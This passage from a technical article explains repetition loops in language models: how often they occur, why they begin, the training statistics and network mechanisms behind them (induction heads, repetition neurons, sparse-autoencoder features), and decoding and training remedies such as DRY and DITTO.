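The totals are also not typical of ordinary use. On the 2025 AIME problems, with the same settings, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 6.7 per cent of cases. Some of the LoopBench problems are questionable. One published example is to find the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and would count as a numerical loop.

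Another example is the problem of finding the shortest path through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9). Each move changes one coordinate by one, and every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of three is forbidden, except the start and the goal. Since each move changes the sum by one, any path has to pass through a point with a sum of three, so no path exists. Unless a model deduces this, it can only keep searching.

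### The moment of onset

In long calculations, the digits can start a loop, because many decimal expansions repeat and soon fill the recent context with copies. Statement loops usually begin when the reasoning is stuck. Duan and colleagues describe models that can neither solve the problem nor stop working on it, so they try the same approaches again. As in the earlier examples, they repeat ideas before they repeat exact wording.

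This early phase can often be detected in the model's activations. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the final-layer activations of eight models to predict statement loops. It flagged 64 to 76 per cent of looping outputs before verbatim repetition began, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms in 24 to 34 per cent of normal outputs.

When verbatim repetition begins, the model's probabilities change abruptly. One can measure this with entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when only one is:

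H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 1.7 bits. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 have an entropy of about 0.01 bits. In the loops that Duan and colleagues plotted, entropy dropped towards zero when the loop began, while in normal reasoning it kept fluctuating.

Just before the drop, words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent. These words often open a new attempt, so they may be a symptom of being stuck and not a cause of the loop. In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* listed the most common starting tokens for loops in an early version of the company's small model LFM2.5-2.6B. "The" began 11.4 per cent of loops, "So" 4.5, "Alternatively" 3.2, "Wait" 2.6 and "But" 2.5. These figures do not show which words raise the risk of a loop, because they do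 not include how often each word appears when no loop follows. "The", for example, is common in any English text.

### Running out of facts

A model can also start repeating itself because it lacks knowledge. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) treat repetition as one of several fallbacks in this situation. They gave models unfinished lists such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the number 1. The rings have only five colours, so a model that continues past the fifth has to invent answers or repeat itself.

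Across 95 such questions, Pythia-12B almost always gave correct answers first, then false ones, then repeats of answers it had already given. Other models and datasets showed the same order, which was very unlikely to be due to chance according to a statistical test. Part of the order is unavoidable, since a list can't repeat an answer before giving it once, but the models could have started repeating without giving false answers first.

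Smaller models and those early in training mostly repeated themselves, while larger and more thoroughly trained ones gave more false answers. Ivgi and colleagues removed the number 25 from the questions so that the models were free to stop. Small Pythia models then averaged 16.4 repeated answers and 2.9 false ones, compared with 9.7 repeated and 6.2 false for large models. At a higher temperature, Pythia-12B also repeated itself less and gave more false answers, and it gave fewer correct ones.

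A model that loops less may therefore know no more than one that loops often. It may instead be making plausible errors where it lacks knowledge, and these are harder to notice. However, these experiments count repeated facts, and repeating a fact, such as naming blue twice in a list, does not by itself make a repetition loop.

The drop in entropy at the onset is consistent with uncertainty as a trigger. Ivgi and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge about the subject, while entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token. They note that once a model has fallen back on repetition, it can assign a high probability to the repeated tokens even though it still lacks the fact.

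### Rates measured later in 2026

Newer small and medium-sized models still loop. In July 2026, Liquid AI reported that Qwen3.5-4B looped at a rate of 22.9 per cent under greedy decoding, on prompts that required a lot of reasoning. In August, *ExpConCAD* (2026), which used language models to turn descriptions of objects into computer-aided designs, reported that Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until its context was full in 8.5 to 10 per cent of samples. This was more likely on hard cases, and it never happened when GPT-5 was used instead.

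In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave programming tasks to seven open reasoning models released in 2025. Under greedy decoding, some models used up their budget of about 32,000 tokens before writing any code, and 94 per cent of those outputs contained a loop. The problem was worse on harder tasks and with smaller Qwen3 models.

One comparison fits the idea that a loop can start when a hard step is next to an easy one. Most models rarely ran out of tokens when asked to predict a short program's output, which only requires following the program's instructions. Several often ran out when asked to find an input that would produce a given output, which may require searching through many candidates. Both tasks have short answers, so answer length can't explain the difference.

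Larger models can loop more than smaller ones. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (June 2026) reported that models with 26 and 31 billion weights often failed to finish on three difficult factual prompts, while two smaller models, E2B and E4B, ended normally in at least 46 of 48 runs at every setting. The prompts were already known to provoke looping, so they are weak evidence of how often it occurs in general.

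At the other extreme, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) examined 45,000 responses from three models in November. Only 31 reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those, or about one in 1,800 of all responses, ended in exact repetition.

Developers also disagree about the stage of training at which loops appear. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on six new Arabic-centred models, describes loops as a failure that supervised fine-tuning introduces, and gives an average loop rate of 13.8 per cent after that stage. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, from January, gives a rate of 15.74 per cent before supervised fine-tuning and 14.98 per cent after it, so that model already tended to loop before fine-tuning.

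## Why models learn to continue repetition, and which parts of the network do it

Models learn self-reinforcement from their training data, because copying from earlier in a text is often the best way to predict what comes next. The name "South Crater" is much more likely to appear in an article where it has already appeared once, and a line that has appeared ten times on a page will probably appear again.

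Yan and colleagues checked how words recur in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, which they cut into windows of 1,024 tokens. For each number n, they computed an average over all words w:

Pₙ = average of P(next token is w | w has already occurred n times)

Pₙ rose with n, just as the models' own predictions do. Yan and colleagues conclude that a model learns self-reinforcement simply by learning to predict such text, and that larger models learn it more fully. The curve alone doesn't prove this, because only very common words, such as "the", and words central to an article reach high counts. A model that predicted words only from their overall frequency, ignoring context, would reproduce part of the rise.

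Li and colleagues sorted 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia passages by hand. About half were grammatical phrases, a quarter were related to the subject of the passage, and a quarter were phrases with few alternatives, such as "pair of". They then hid the earlier occurrences from GPT-2 and measured how much less probable the later ones became. Only the subject-related pairs became noticeably less probable. GPT-2 had learned to look back for names and topics, which it could not have predicted otherwise, but it could predict the grammatical phrases without doing so.

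### Repetition in the training text

If this is where the tendency comes from, more repetitive training text should produce more repetitive models. Li and colleagues measured repetition as the share of word pairs that duplicate another pair in the same text:

rep-2 = 1 − (number of different word pairs) / (number of word pairs)

"The edge of the edge of the edge" contains seven word pairs but only three different ones, so its rep-2 is 57 per cent. The researchers took five collections, including Wikipedia articles, legal texts and medical papers. They ranked the texts in each collection by rep-2, divided them into six parts of equal length and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within each collection, the models trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitive text.

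The models' output also contained more than ten times as much repetition as their training text. Greedy decoding must be responsible for much of this, because a model that had learned its training text perfectly would produce only as much repetition as that text contains if sampled at temperature 1.

Repetitive documents may also differ from others in other ways, so Li and colleagues ran another experiment on full datasets. While training GPT-2, they identified phrases that occurred more than once in each text and, with a probability of 0.6, hid them from the model's view of the context. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows the results for Wikipedia text under greedy decoding. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

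| Training method | rep-2 of the output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| (Human text) | 3.56% | – |

With the repeated phrases hidden, the model still had to predict words that had occurred before, but it had much less opportunity to learn to copy them. Its output contained some inappropriate repeats but not the endless loops that ordinary GPT-2 often fell into. This is good evidence that learning to copy leads to looping. The perplexity column shows that the model also became worse at predicting real text, and by more than the random control did, because copying is useful for prediction.

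The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, had a rep-2 of 47.79 per cent before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues reduced this to 15.08 per cent by fine-tuning the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies with little repetition. Fine-tuning it instead on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which has almost twice as much repetition as Alpaca, raised rep-2 to 54.10 per cent. Instruction tuning therefore does not always reduce repetition, though the two datasets also differ in style and content, which may explain some of the difference. Repetition also fell with model size in the OPT family, sharply up to 6.7 billion weights and slowly after that, but the 66-billion-weight model still repeated itself a great deal.

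### One loop in a thousand

Human writers rarely repeat a sentence back to back, so recurring names and topics can't fully explain why the probability of a sentence approaches 1 after enough copies. A few training texts that consist only of repetition could explain it.

Pipis and colleagues tested this with the hard-junction puzzle, in which ordinary training walks jump back to the start with probability 0.3. They replaced one in a thousand training walks with a walk that only goes back and forth between the start and the junction. Early in a puzzle, the model trained with these looping walks gave much the same probabilities as the model trained without them. But each time its walk returned to the junction, the probability of jumping back to the start rose, and in most of 4,000 greedy walks it approached 1. The probability did not rise in the model trained without the looping walks.

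Training on the looping examples also made sampling less effective. In the version of the puzzle where training walks never explored wrong paths, the model at temperature 0.2 jumped back from the junction an average of 33.52 times per puzzle, up from 6.16, and its accuracy fell from 19.83 to 9.95 per cent.

A short calculation shows how so few examples can have this effect. Suppose a text is either a pure loop, which always repeats, or ordinary text, which repeats with probability 0.3 at each opportunity. One text in a thousand is a loop. After n repeats in a row, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

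P(loop) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.3ⁿ)

and the probability of a further repeat is

P(repeat) = P(loop) + 0.3 × (1 − P(loop))

| Repeats so far | Probability that the text is a loop | Probability of a further repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 58% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 99.4% | above 0.99 |

After three repeats, a loop is still unlikely, because ordinary text produces three in a row about once in 37 texts, far more often than loops occur. Ordinary text produces ten in a row only about once in 170,000 texts, so by then a loop is by far the more likely explanation.

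Each repeat multiplies the odds of a loop by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, so even if only one text in a million were a loop, the switch would come only about six repeats later. If loops in the training data had a probability of, say, 0.99 of continuing rather than ending, the prediction would level off at 0.99. This could be why the curves that Xu and colleagues measured level off.

Real networks follow this calculation only roughly. In the puzzle with five equally likely paths, an ordinary walk repeats a given path with a probability of only 0.2, so each repeat should be even stronger evidence of a loop. Yet Pipis and colleagues needed ten times as many looping walks, 1 per cent of the training data, to produce the effect. One likely reason is that jumping back to the start is easier to learn than repeating a particular path from several steps earlier. With this larger share of looping walks, the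 average probability of the most-used path rose from 0.209 at the first visit to the junction to 0.797 at the tenth. The walks that lasted until the tenth visit had started at 0.210, so the rise does not come from more repetitive walks lasting longer.

The calculation also fails for random strings. Ordinary text almost never repeats a string like "fría backed rounds Manganiello", so a single repeat should be nearly conclusive evidence of a loop, and the probability of another repeat should rise faster than for a normal sentence. In Xu and colleagues' small model, it rose more slowly, though larger models came closer to the ideal.

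It is also unclear how common loops are in real training data. Pipis and colleagues suggest that pretraining data may include a few texts in which a passage repeats many times, but their experiment used artificial walks and didn't count such texts. They did find the same build-up of confidence in a real model, OpenThinker3-1.5B. In both examples, the letter-pairing problem and the divisibility problem, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 once the final loop had begun.

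### A model's own output as evidence

Under Bayes' rule, each repeat is evidence about the kind of text it appears in. This inference is reasonable in pretraining because the text comes from outside the model. During generation, the model produces the repeats itself, so that justification no longer applies.

At the hard junction, for example, greedy decoding jumps back every time, whatever kind of text this is. The repeats are certain in both cases, so they carry no information:

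P(loop) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 1) = 0.001

A predictor that took this into account would always keep the probability of a further repeat at 0.30. It would still loop under greedy decoding, as a Markov program would, but sampling at temperature 1 would end the loop almost at once, even after a thousand repeats.

Pretraining doesn't reward this correction, because none of the training text depends on the model's own choices. It is harder to say whether a model should make the correction, because a model that ignored its earlier output would lose what it had already worked out and contradict itself. The model would have to use that output as a record of its work so far without also treating it as evidence that the document is repetitive.

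Reinforcement learning might teach this, because it trains the model on text the model has produced. Pipis and colleagues offer a little evidence, which is discouraging. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43 per cent of greedy responses, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version with some additional reinforcement learning, looped in 45 per cent. That additional training was light, though, so heavier training might have a different effect.

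### Induction heads

The statistics explain why copying helps a model predict text, but not how a network copies. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while neurons work on the numbers for one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

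One type of attention head specialises in copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs more than once. An induction head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it raises the score of that token. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

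1. A head in an early layer passes information from each token to the one after it. The numbers for the first "sat" now include the information that "cat" came before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with this stored information. It finds a match at the first "sat" and gives that position most of its attention.
3. The head copies "sat" and so makes it more likely as the next token.

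Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead to "on", then to each remaining word of the sentence. The procedure needs two heads in different layers, and in earlier work Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models with two layers but not in models with one. It works for any tokens, which explains how a model can continue a random string that never appeared in its training data.

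An induction head can also produce self-reinforcement, because further copies offer it further matches. Suppose the head gives each matching position 50 times as much weight as any other position, the text before the loop has 100 tokens, and the loop is 10 tokens long. After k copies, the share of attention that goes to matching positions is

50k / (50k + 9k + 100)

This rises from 31 per cent after one copy to 54 per cent after three and 72 per cent after ten, then levels off at 85 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the final probability also depends on the rest of the network, but the curve has the right shape.

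Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and quite suddenly, and most of the improvement in in-context learning came at the same time. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement shifted to that point too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues say they have only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

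Some researchers go further and attribute loops to these heads. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory of "induction head toxicity", which a different Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to this theory, induction heads sometimes come to outweigh the other heads in scoring the next token, so the model copies rigidly and its entropy collapses. This fits the sudden drop in entropy that Duan and colleagues saw when loops began, but it doesn't explain why this happens in one text and not in another.

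### Repetition neurons

Neurons are also involved. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied three English models and one Japanese model with roughly 2 to 3 billion weights each. They collected 1,000 texts from each model in which it had begun to repeat itself, and marked the point where the repeated passage started for the second time. For every neuron n, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens after this point with the average over the 30 tokens before it:

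Δₙ = (average after the onset) − (average before the onset)

Only a few neurons had a high Δₙ, and Hiraoka and Inui call these repetition neurons. Most were in the last layer, with a second group in the middle layers. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the four strongest became more active as the repetition went on.

To test whether the repetition neurons cause repetition, the researchers set them to zero from the onset of repetition in 100 new repetitive texts from each model. This removed the repetition from up to 25 per cent of the texts, or 35 per cent with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had less effect. The researchers then added 1 to the activation of the same neurons in texts without repetition. Gemma-2B didn't start repeating immediately. In one example, it finished its sentence and then copied text from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons encourage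 copying from the context in general, not just repeating the latest word.

Hiraoka and Inui estimate that these neurons account for roughly 30 per cent of the repetition problem and leave the rest unexplained. Activating random neurons also caused a good deal of repetition, though less than activating these neurons did, so a model may start to repeat itself whenever something disturbs it badly enough.

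Hiraoka and Inui found that repetition neurons and induction heads were partly concentrated in related layers in Gemma-2B, but they found no strong match in the other two English models, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. One might expect a match if repetition neurons merely acted on the output of induction heads.

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) compared the two by switching them off in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ten examples of a simple task, such as telling strings with a repeated pattern ("XHXH") from strings without one, then measured how many of the patterned strings it still recognised. Switching off one induction head, out of the model's 1,024 attention heads, made little difference, but switching off three or more cut recognition of letter patterns by about 76 per cent. Switching off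 up to 250 repetition neurons in the late layers cut it by as much as 60 per cent, while doing so in the early or middle layers had only a modest effect.

Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect a pattern first and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce it in the output. The results are consistent with this order but don't prove it, because removing either part causes similar losses, and this could also happen if the two worked side by side. The neurons in the middle layers are an exception. Silencing them reduced repetitive output but largely preserved the model's ability to recognise patterns, so recognising patterns and repeating them are overlapping but not identical abilities.

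### Features that also serve ordinary copying

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to identify. Researchers can instead train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. It learns a long list of directions in the space of activations, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers can then add a multiple of one feature to the activations, or subtract it, and see how the output changes.

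Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used this method on GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To find the layers that matter most for repetition, they first gave the models prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" rather than "Jackson", a similar word that would break the pattern. The middle and final layers contributed most, as in Hiraoka and Inui's work. They then amplified the features in those layers one at a time and kept the ones that made the output repetitive.

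Yao and colleagues chose the features this way, so it is unsurprising that amplifying them causes repetition. Deactivating the same features is a more informative test. It reduced repetition, and they report no harm to the models' performance.

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) published sparse autoencoders for seven of the Qwen team's models. To find repetition features, they collected outputs in which a model had fallen into endless repetition on its own, and compared each feature's activation at the first and last occurrence of the same token. Because the token is the same both times, a difference in activation is more likely to come from the repetition than from the token itself. In an example from Qwen3-8B, one such feature's activation rose sharply when the loop began and stayed high, but remained near zero in a normal response.

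Suppressing these features made repetitive outputs less repetitive, and amplifying them made normal outputs start to repeat, so the features help cause loops.

The features that were highly active during loops were also highly active when Qwen3-8B repeated a user's request word for word, as the user had asked, and when it restated the options of a multiple-choice question before discussing them. Deng and colleagues had expected loops and useful repetition to involve different features. The model appears to use the same features for copying whether or not the task calls for it, which agrees with the statistical explanation that looping is a useful skill applied in the wrong place. Deng and colleagues decided against training the model to suppress these features because that might have damaged normal copying.

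### Two routes to the same loop

Most of these studies treat repetition as having a single mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon asked whether two loops with exactly the same words could come from different processes. They started with "natural" loops, which Pythia-1.4B had fallen into after an ordinary sentence opening. For each one, they built a second prompt that contained only the repeated passage, twice in a row. They call the resulting loops "induced" because the prompt gives the model a pattern to copy. Under greedy decoding, both prompts lead to the same looping text, so a difference inside the model can't come from the words in the loop.

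The first difference was in confidence. The model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle in natural loops, but in induced loops the probability started much lower and rose steeply around the second cycle. After several cycles, the model was nearly certain in both cases. Part of the early gap follows from the experiment's design. Mahaut and Franzon selected the natural prompts because they led to a loop, whereas the first copy in an induced prompt has no earlier text to make it likely.

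The attention heads provide stronger evidence. Mahaut and Franzon translated the output of each head into scores for tokens, then compared the token that would continue the loop with its strongest rival. A positive value means that the head favours the loop. Four heads stood out:

| Head | Natural loops | Induced loops |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | peaks at the second cycle, then fades | strong throughout, reaching 0.15 |
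| Layer 9, head 9 | peaks at the second cycle, still near 0.15 at the eighth | falls below zero by the eighth cycle |
| Layer 8, head 12 | about 0.15 | negative |
| Layer 10, head 2 | never above 0.05 | about 0.15 |

The other heads also behaved differently in the two kinds of loop. In natural loops, most of them promoted the repetition a little and none suppressed it much. In induced loops, most had almost no effect, but a few suppressed the repetition, and their number and strength grew with each cycle.

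The two kinds of loop also responded differently to top-p sampling. In one case, the natural prompt was an advertisement for a film download, and greedy decoding continued it with an endless advertisement for another film, "Mortal Kombat: Legacy". Sampling from the same prompt at p = 0.2 produced a loop about a different film, and at higher values the loop disappeared. The induced prompt produced the "Mortal Kombat" loop at every setting, including p = 1. Across the dataset, induced loops with several copies in the prompt kept nearly the same text under sampling, while the text of natural loops varied more.

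These findings come mainly from one model of moderate size. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, the same two heads dominated in both conditions, so the separation may appear only in larger networks. Pythia-6.9B showed a pattern similar to the 1.4-billion model's, but Mahaut and Franzon had to run it at reduced numerical precision and consider those results less reliable. They also measured each head's contribution without switching any heads off, so they can't say how much a loop depends on a particular head.

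Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that induction heads alone cause the loops. If they did, natural and induced loops should look alike inside the model, but the two differ, most of all in the early cycles, before there is much to copy. The network that Pipis and colleagues trained on the hard-junction puzzle is further evidence against the idea, because it looped even though the probability of jumping back did not rise as the loop went on.

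Defenders of the induction account have two replies. Mahaut and Franzon did not test which of their heads meet Olsson and colleagues' definition, and a model can have many induction heads, so different heads might still perform the same function. Olsson and colleagues also argue that induction heads can match tokens that are similar but not identical, which might explain loops that repeat an idea in different words as well as verbatim ones. But the more kinds of similarity the theory allows, the harder it is to find a loop that would count against it.

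Mahaut and Franzon suggest a way to combine the two views. In natural loops, the two shared heads peak only at the second cycle, when the context contains two identical passages, as an induced prompt does from the start. Ordinary prediction, spread over many heads, may therefore produce the first repeats, after which the copying heads respond to them as they would to any repeated pattern. Switching off the shared heads during natural loops could test this. If the explanation is right, the first two cycles should still occur, and the later ones should become easier to interrupt.

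## Methods that prevent or break loops

A remedy for loops can change which token the software picks, the probabilities the model has learned, or the activity inside the network. Remedies that change only the choice of token leave the tendency to repeat in place, so loops can return once the remedy is turned off. Raising the temperature is one of these remedies, and it is a stopgap when a model has learned large errors. Any remedy can also do harm, because models need to repeat some text, such as names, code and quotations.

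### Penalties on single tokens

A common remedy is the repetition penalty, which Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019. Before choosing each token, the software lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. It divides a positive score by a constant slightly above 1 and multiplies a negative score by the same constant.

Suppose the text so far is "Anna waited for Ben. When he arrived, he hugged", and the next word should be "Anna". In this invented example, "Anna" has a score of 6 and "Emma", a name that has not occurred, has 5. If all other tokens have negligible probability, "Anna" has a probability of 73 per cent. A repetition penalty of 1.3 lowers its score to 4.6 and leaves "Emma" at 5. The probability of "Anna" falls to about 40 per cent, so greedy decoding wrongly picks "Emma".

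Similar damage occurs in practice. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis and colleagues applied a penalty of 1.3 to Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, and asked it 30 times to write a program in Rust. In 22 cases, the syntax deteriorated until the output hit the length limit. In one, the model replaced the command "writeln!", which it had already used, with "writable!", which does not exist. The penalty also changed its refusals from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 did not harm the code.

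Zhu and colleagues reduced this kind of damage by penalising only tokens from the last 100 positions. They also added a correction that stops the text from ending too early. On GPT-2 XL, the combination scored 95 out of 100 for similarity to human text, compared with 81 for the ordinary penalty.

A penalty mild enough to spare normal text is often too weak to end an established loop. Chen and Wang explain this with log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the probability of continuing the loop. Top-p sampling at 0.9 locks the loop once q reaches 0.9, or log-odds of 2.2. Subtracting 1 from the loop token's score lowers its log-odds by 1 if its rivals carry no penalty, so the loop locks once the unpenalized q reaches 0.961.

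After 200 pasted copies, the median log-odds in their eleven models lay between 6 and 18, far above either threshold. A presence penalty, which subtracts the same amount however often a token has appeared, therefore did little. In ten of the models, 77 to 100 per cent of the passages stayed locked at a penalty strength of 1. *LZ Penalty* (2025) gives the same reason for the failure of the ordinary repetition penalty, which also ignores how often a token has appeared.

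A frequency penalty grows with each occurrence of a token. When Chen and Wang applied one to the whole context, no passage was still stuck in a loop at the end. But the penalty also grows with every comma and "the", so it distorts long texts that contain no loop.

N-gram blocking forbids any sequence of n tokens from occurring twice. Setting n to 4 prevents verbatim loops of any length, but it also prevents the model from using any four-token name more than once.

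### DRY

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend a verbatim match with earlier text. At each step, the software compares the end of the context with everything before it. If the last n tokens have occurred earlier in the same order, it lowers the score of the token that followed them there. With the usual settings, the penalty starts at n = 2:

penalty = 0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻²

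| Matching tokens | Penalty | Odds of continuing the match, at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | divided by 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | divided by 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | divided by 12 |
| 5 | 4.3 | divided by 73 |
| 6 | 7.5 | divided by 1,800 |
| 7 | 13.1 | divided by 500,000 |

In the example, the word "hugged" has not occurred before, so there is no match to extend, and DRY leaves the probability of "Anna" at 73 per cent. If the model later began to repeat the second sentence, the penalty would grow with each word. By the time it reached "hugged", seven tokens would match, counting the comma and the full stop before "When", and the penalty would make "Anna" almost impossible.

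Lists, tables and dialogue repeat their layout by design, so DRY never penalises "sequence breakers" and stops counting a match when it reaches one. By default, these are tokens containing a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed DRY in 2024, and several popular programs for running open models adopted it before anyone had tested it in a controlled study. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues published such a study, *Don't Repeat Yourself*, in August 2026. They generated 16,566 texts with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights and counted the steps at which the chosen token extended a match of at least four tokens. They also tested the larger Llama-3-70B's mathematical accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

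| Method | Steps that extend a match | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 88.4% |
| n-gram blocking | 4.3% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 6.5% | 92.0% |

DRY cut the share of such steps by 47 per cent. A control that penalised random tokens equally often had almost no effect (12.1 per cent), so the benefit comes from finding matches, not from disturbing the model. On Llama-3-70B, DRY reduced the share from 8.8 to 4.2 per cent. The measure also counts names, refrains and quotations that ought to recur, so a 47 per cent reduction in matches does not mean 47 per cent fewer loops.

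In a blind comparison of 600 pairs of texts, raters judged DRY better than no remedy at avoiding loops in 48 per cent of cases and worse in 7 per cent. When DRY was compared with a repetition penalty of 1.15, they preferred DRY's formatting in 64 per cent of cases and the penalty's in 8 per cent. Some raters noted that the penalty had produced the wrong speaker names, like the "Emma" in the example.

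### What DRY misses and what it costs

In October 2026, however, Chen and Wang reported that DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set of problems. They attribute the loss to the penalty starting early, since derivations have to use the same expressions repeatedly. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement, but DRY can evidently reduce accuracy in some models that reason at length.

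Chen and Wang also found that sequence breakers can prevent DRY from stopping a loop. In a JSON record, quotation marks and colons act as breakers and may be only a few tokens apart. If the longest run between breakers is six tokens, the match is at most five tokens long, and the penalty stays at 4.3 or less however many times the record has repeated. Of the passages with runs of six that had locked under top-p sampling, 61 per cent stayed locked under DRY, compared with only 0.2 per cent of those with runs of eight. Removing the breakers fixes this problem but roughly halves the share of valid JSON.

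Their solution is a second penalty based on the number of repeats. It depends on how often the last 24 tokens, including breakers, have occurred before with the same continuation, and it triples with each further occurrence. They generated 1,800 structured texts with five models. Adding this count penalty to DRY reduced the number of texts with loops from 167 to 34, and the number of loops that ran to the length limit from 150 to 0.

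Without DRY's original penalty, the count penalty allowed 92 loops, one of which reached the limit, and accuracy on the mathematics problems returned to normal. The count penalty alone can stop a loop only after a few repetitions, but it lets a derivation reuse its expressions freely.

DRY makes models much worse at useful copying. When users asked for verbatim repetition, models complied more than 90 per cent of the time without DRY and about 10 per cent of the time with it, whether or not Chen and Wang added the count penalty. On a stricter set of copying tasks, one model succeeded in 126 of 160 attempts with default settings, 29 with DRY, and 76 with the count penalty alone. Another succeeded in 120, 17, and 62 of 160 attempts under the same settings.

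None of these penalties removes self-reinforcement. Unless someone trims the copies from the context, they keep raising the probability the model assigns to another copy, which the software then lowers. DRY also works only on exact matches, as Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge, so a model can still repeat the same idea in new words.

### Training against repetition

Training can change the probabilities themselves. Most training methods show the model a repeated passage and penalise it for continuing the repetition. Pipis and colleagues instead ended the loops in one of their puzzles by training the model on walks that favoured untried paths.

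Xu and colleagues designed DITTO to reverse self-reinforcement directly. They take a sentence from the training text and paste copies of it until the model's input is full. For each token in each copy, the loss is

loss = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ × pₙ₋₁|)

Here pₙ is the token's probability in the current copy, pₙ₋₁ is its probability in the previous copy, which training treats as fixed, and λ is a decay factor. With λ at 0.5, the loss is zero when the probability halves from one copy to the next. A token with a probability of 0.8 has a target of 0.4 in the next copy and, if the model meets that, 0.2 in the one after. If the probability rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the gap to the target would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. With λ at 1, training would only keep the probability from changing.

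Half of the training updates use these artificial loops and half use ordinary text. Xu and colleagues expect the model to learn which repetition is useful by training on both.

They compared DITTO with unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019. This method lowers the probability p of a token that should not come next:

loss = −log(1 − p)

This loss reaches zero only when p does, so it pushes the probability of an unwanted repeat towards zero from its first appearance. In the original method, the unwanted tokens include those already in the context, even if they need to appear again. The table gives results under greedy decoding for one version that penalises both repeated tokens and longer repeated sequences.

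| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44.20% | 14.50% | 25.68 |
| Unlikelihood | 7.60% | 0.05% | 25.95 |
| DITTO | 22.00% | 2.85% | 24.33 |
| (Human text) | 1.10% | 0.01% | – |

Unlikelihood training removed more repetition than DITTO, but its continuations often had little to do with the opening text. Human raters preferred DITTO's continuations in 65 per cent of comparisons.

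Xu and colleagues then reran their test with pasted copies. After unlikelihood training, the probability of a sentence still rose with almost every copy, so the method reduced repetition in the output without removing self-reinforcement. After DITTO, the probability fell quickly as copies were added. This is the most direct evidence that training can remove the tendency, though the test closely resembles DITTO's own training data, and the model still repeated far more than people do. DITTO's lower perplexity suggests that ordinary copying survived, but it doesn't show whether the model would still write a sentence ten times if a user asked.

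### Learning when to stop

In November 2026, He, Yi and colleagues applied unlikelihood training more selectively in *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*. They started from a method that trains a model on its own solutions, using target probabilities from a frozen copy of the model that is also shown the correct solution. Models trained this way sometimes stopped too early and sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the token limit.

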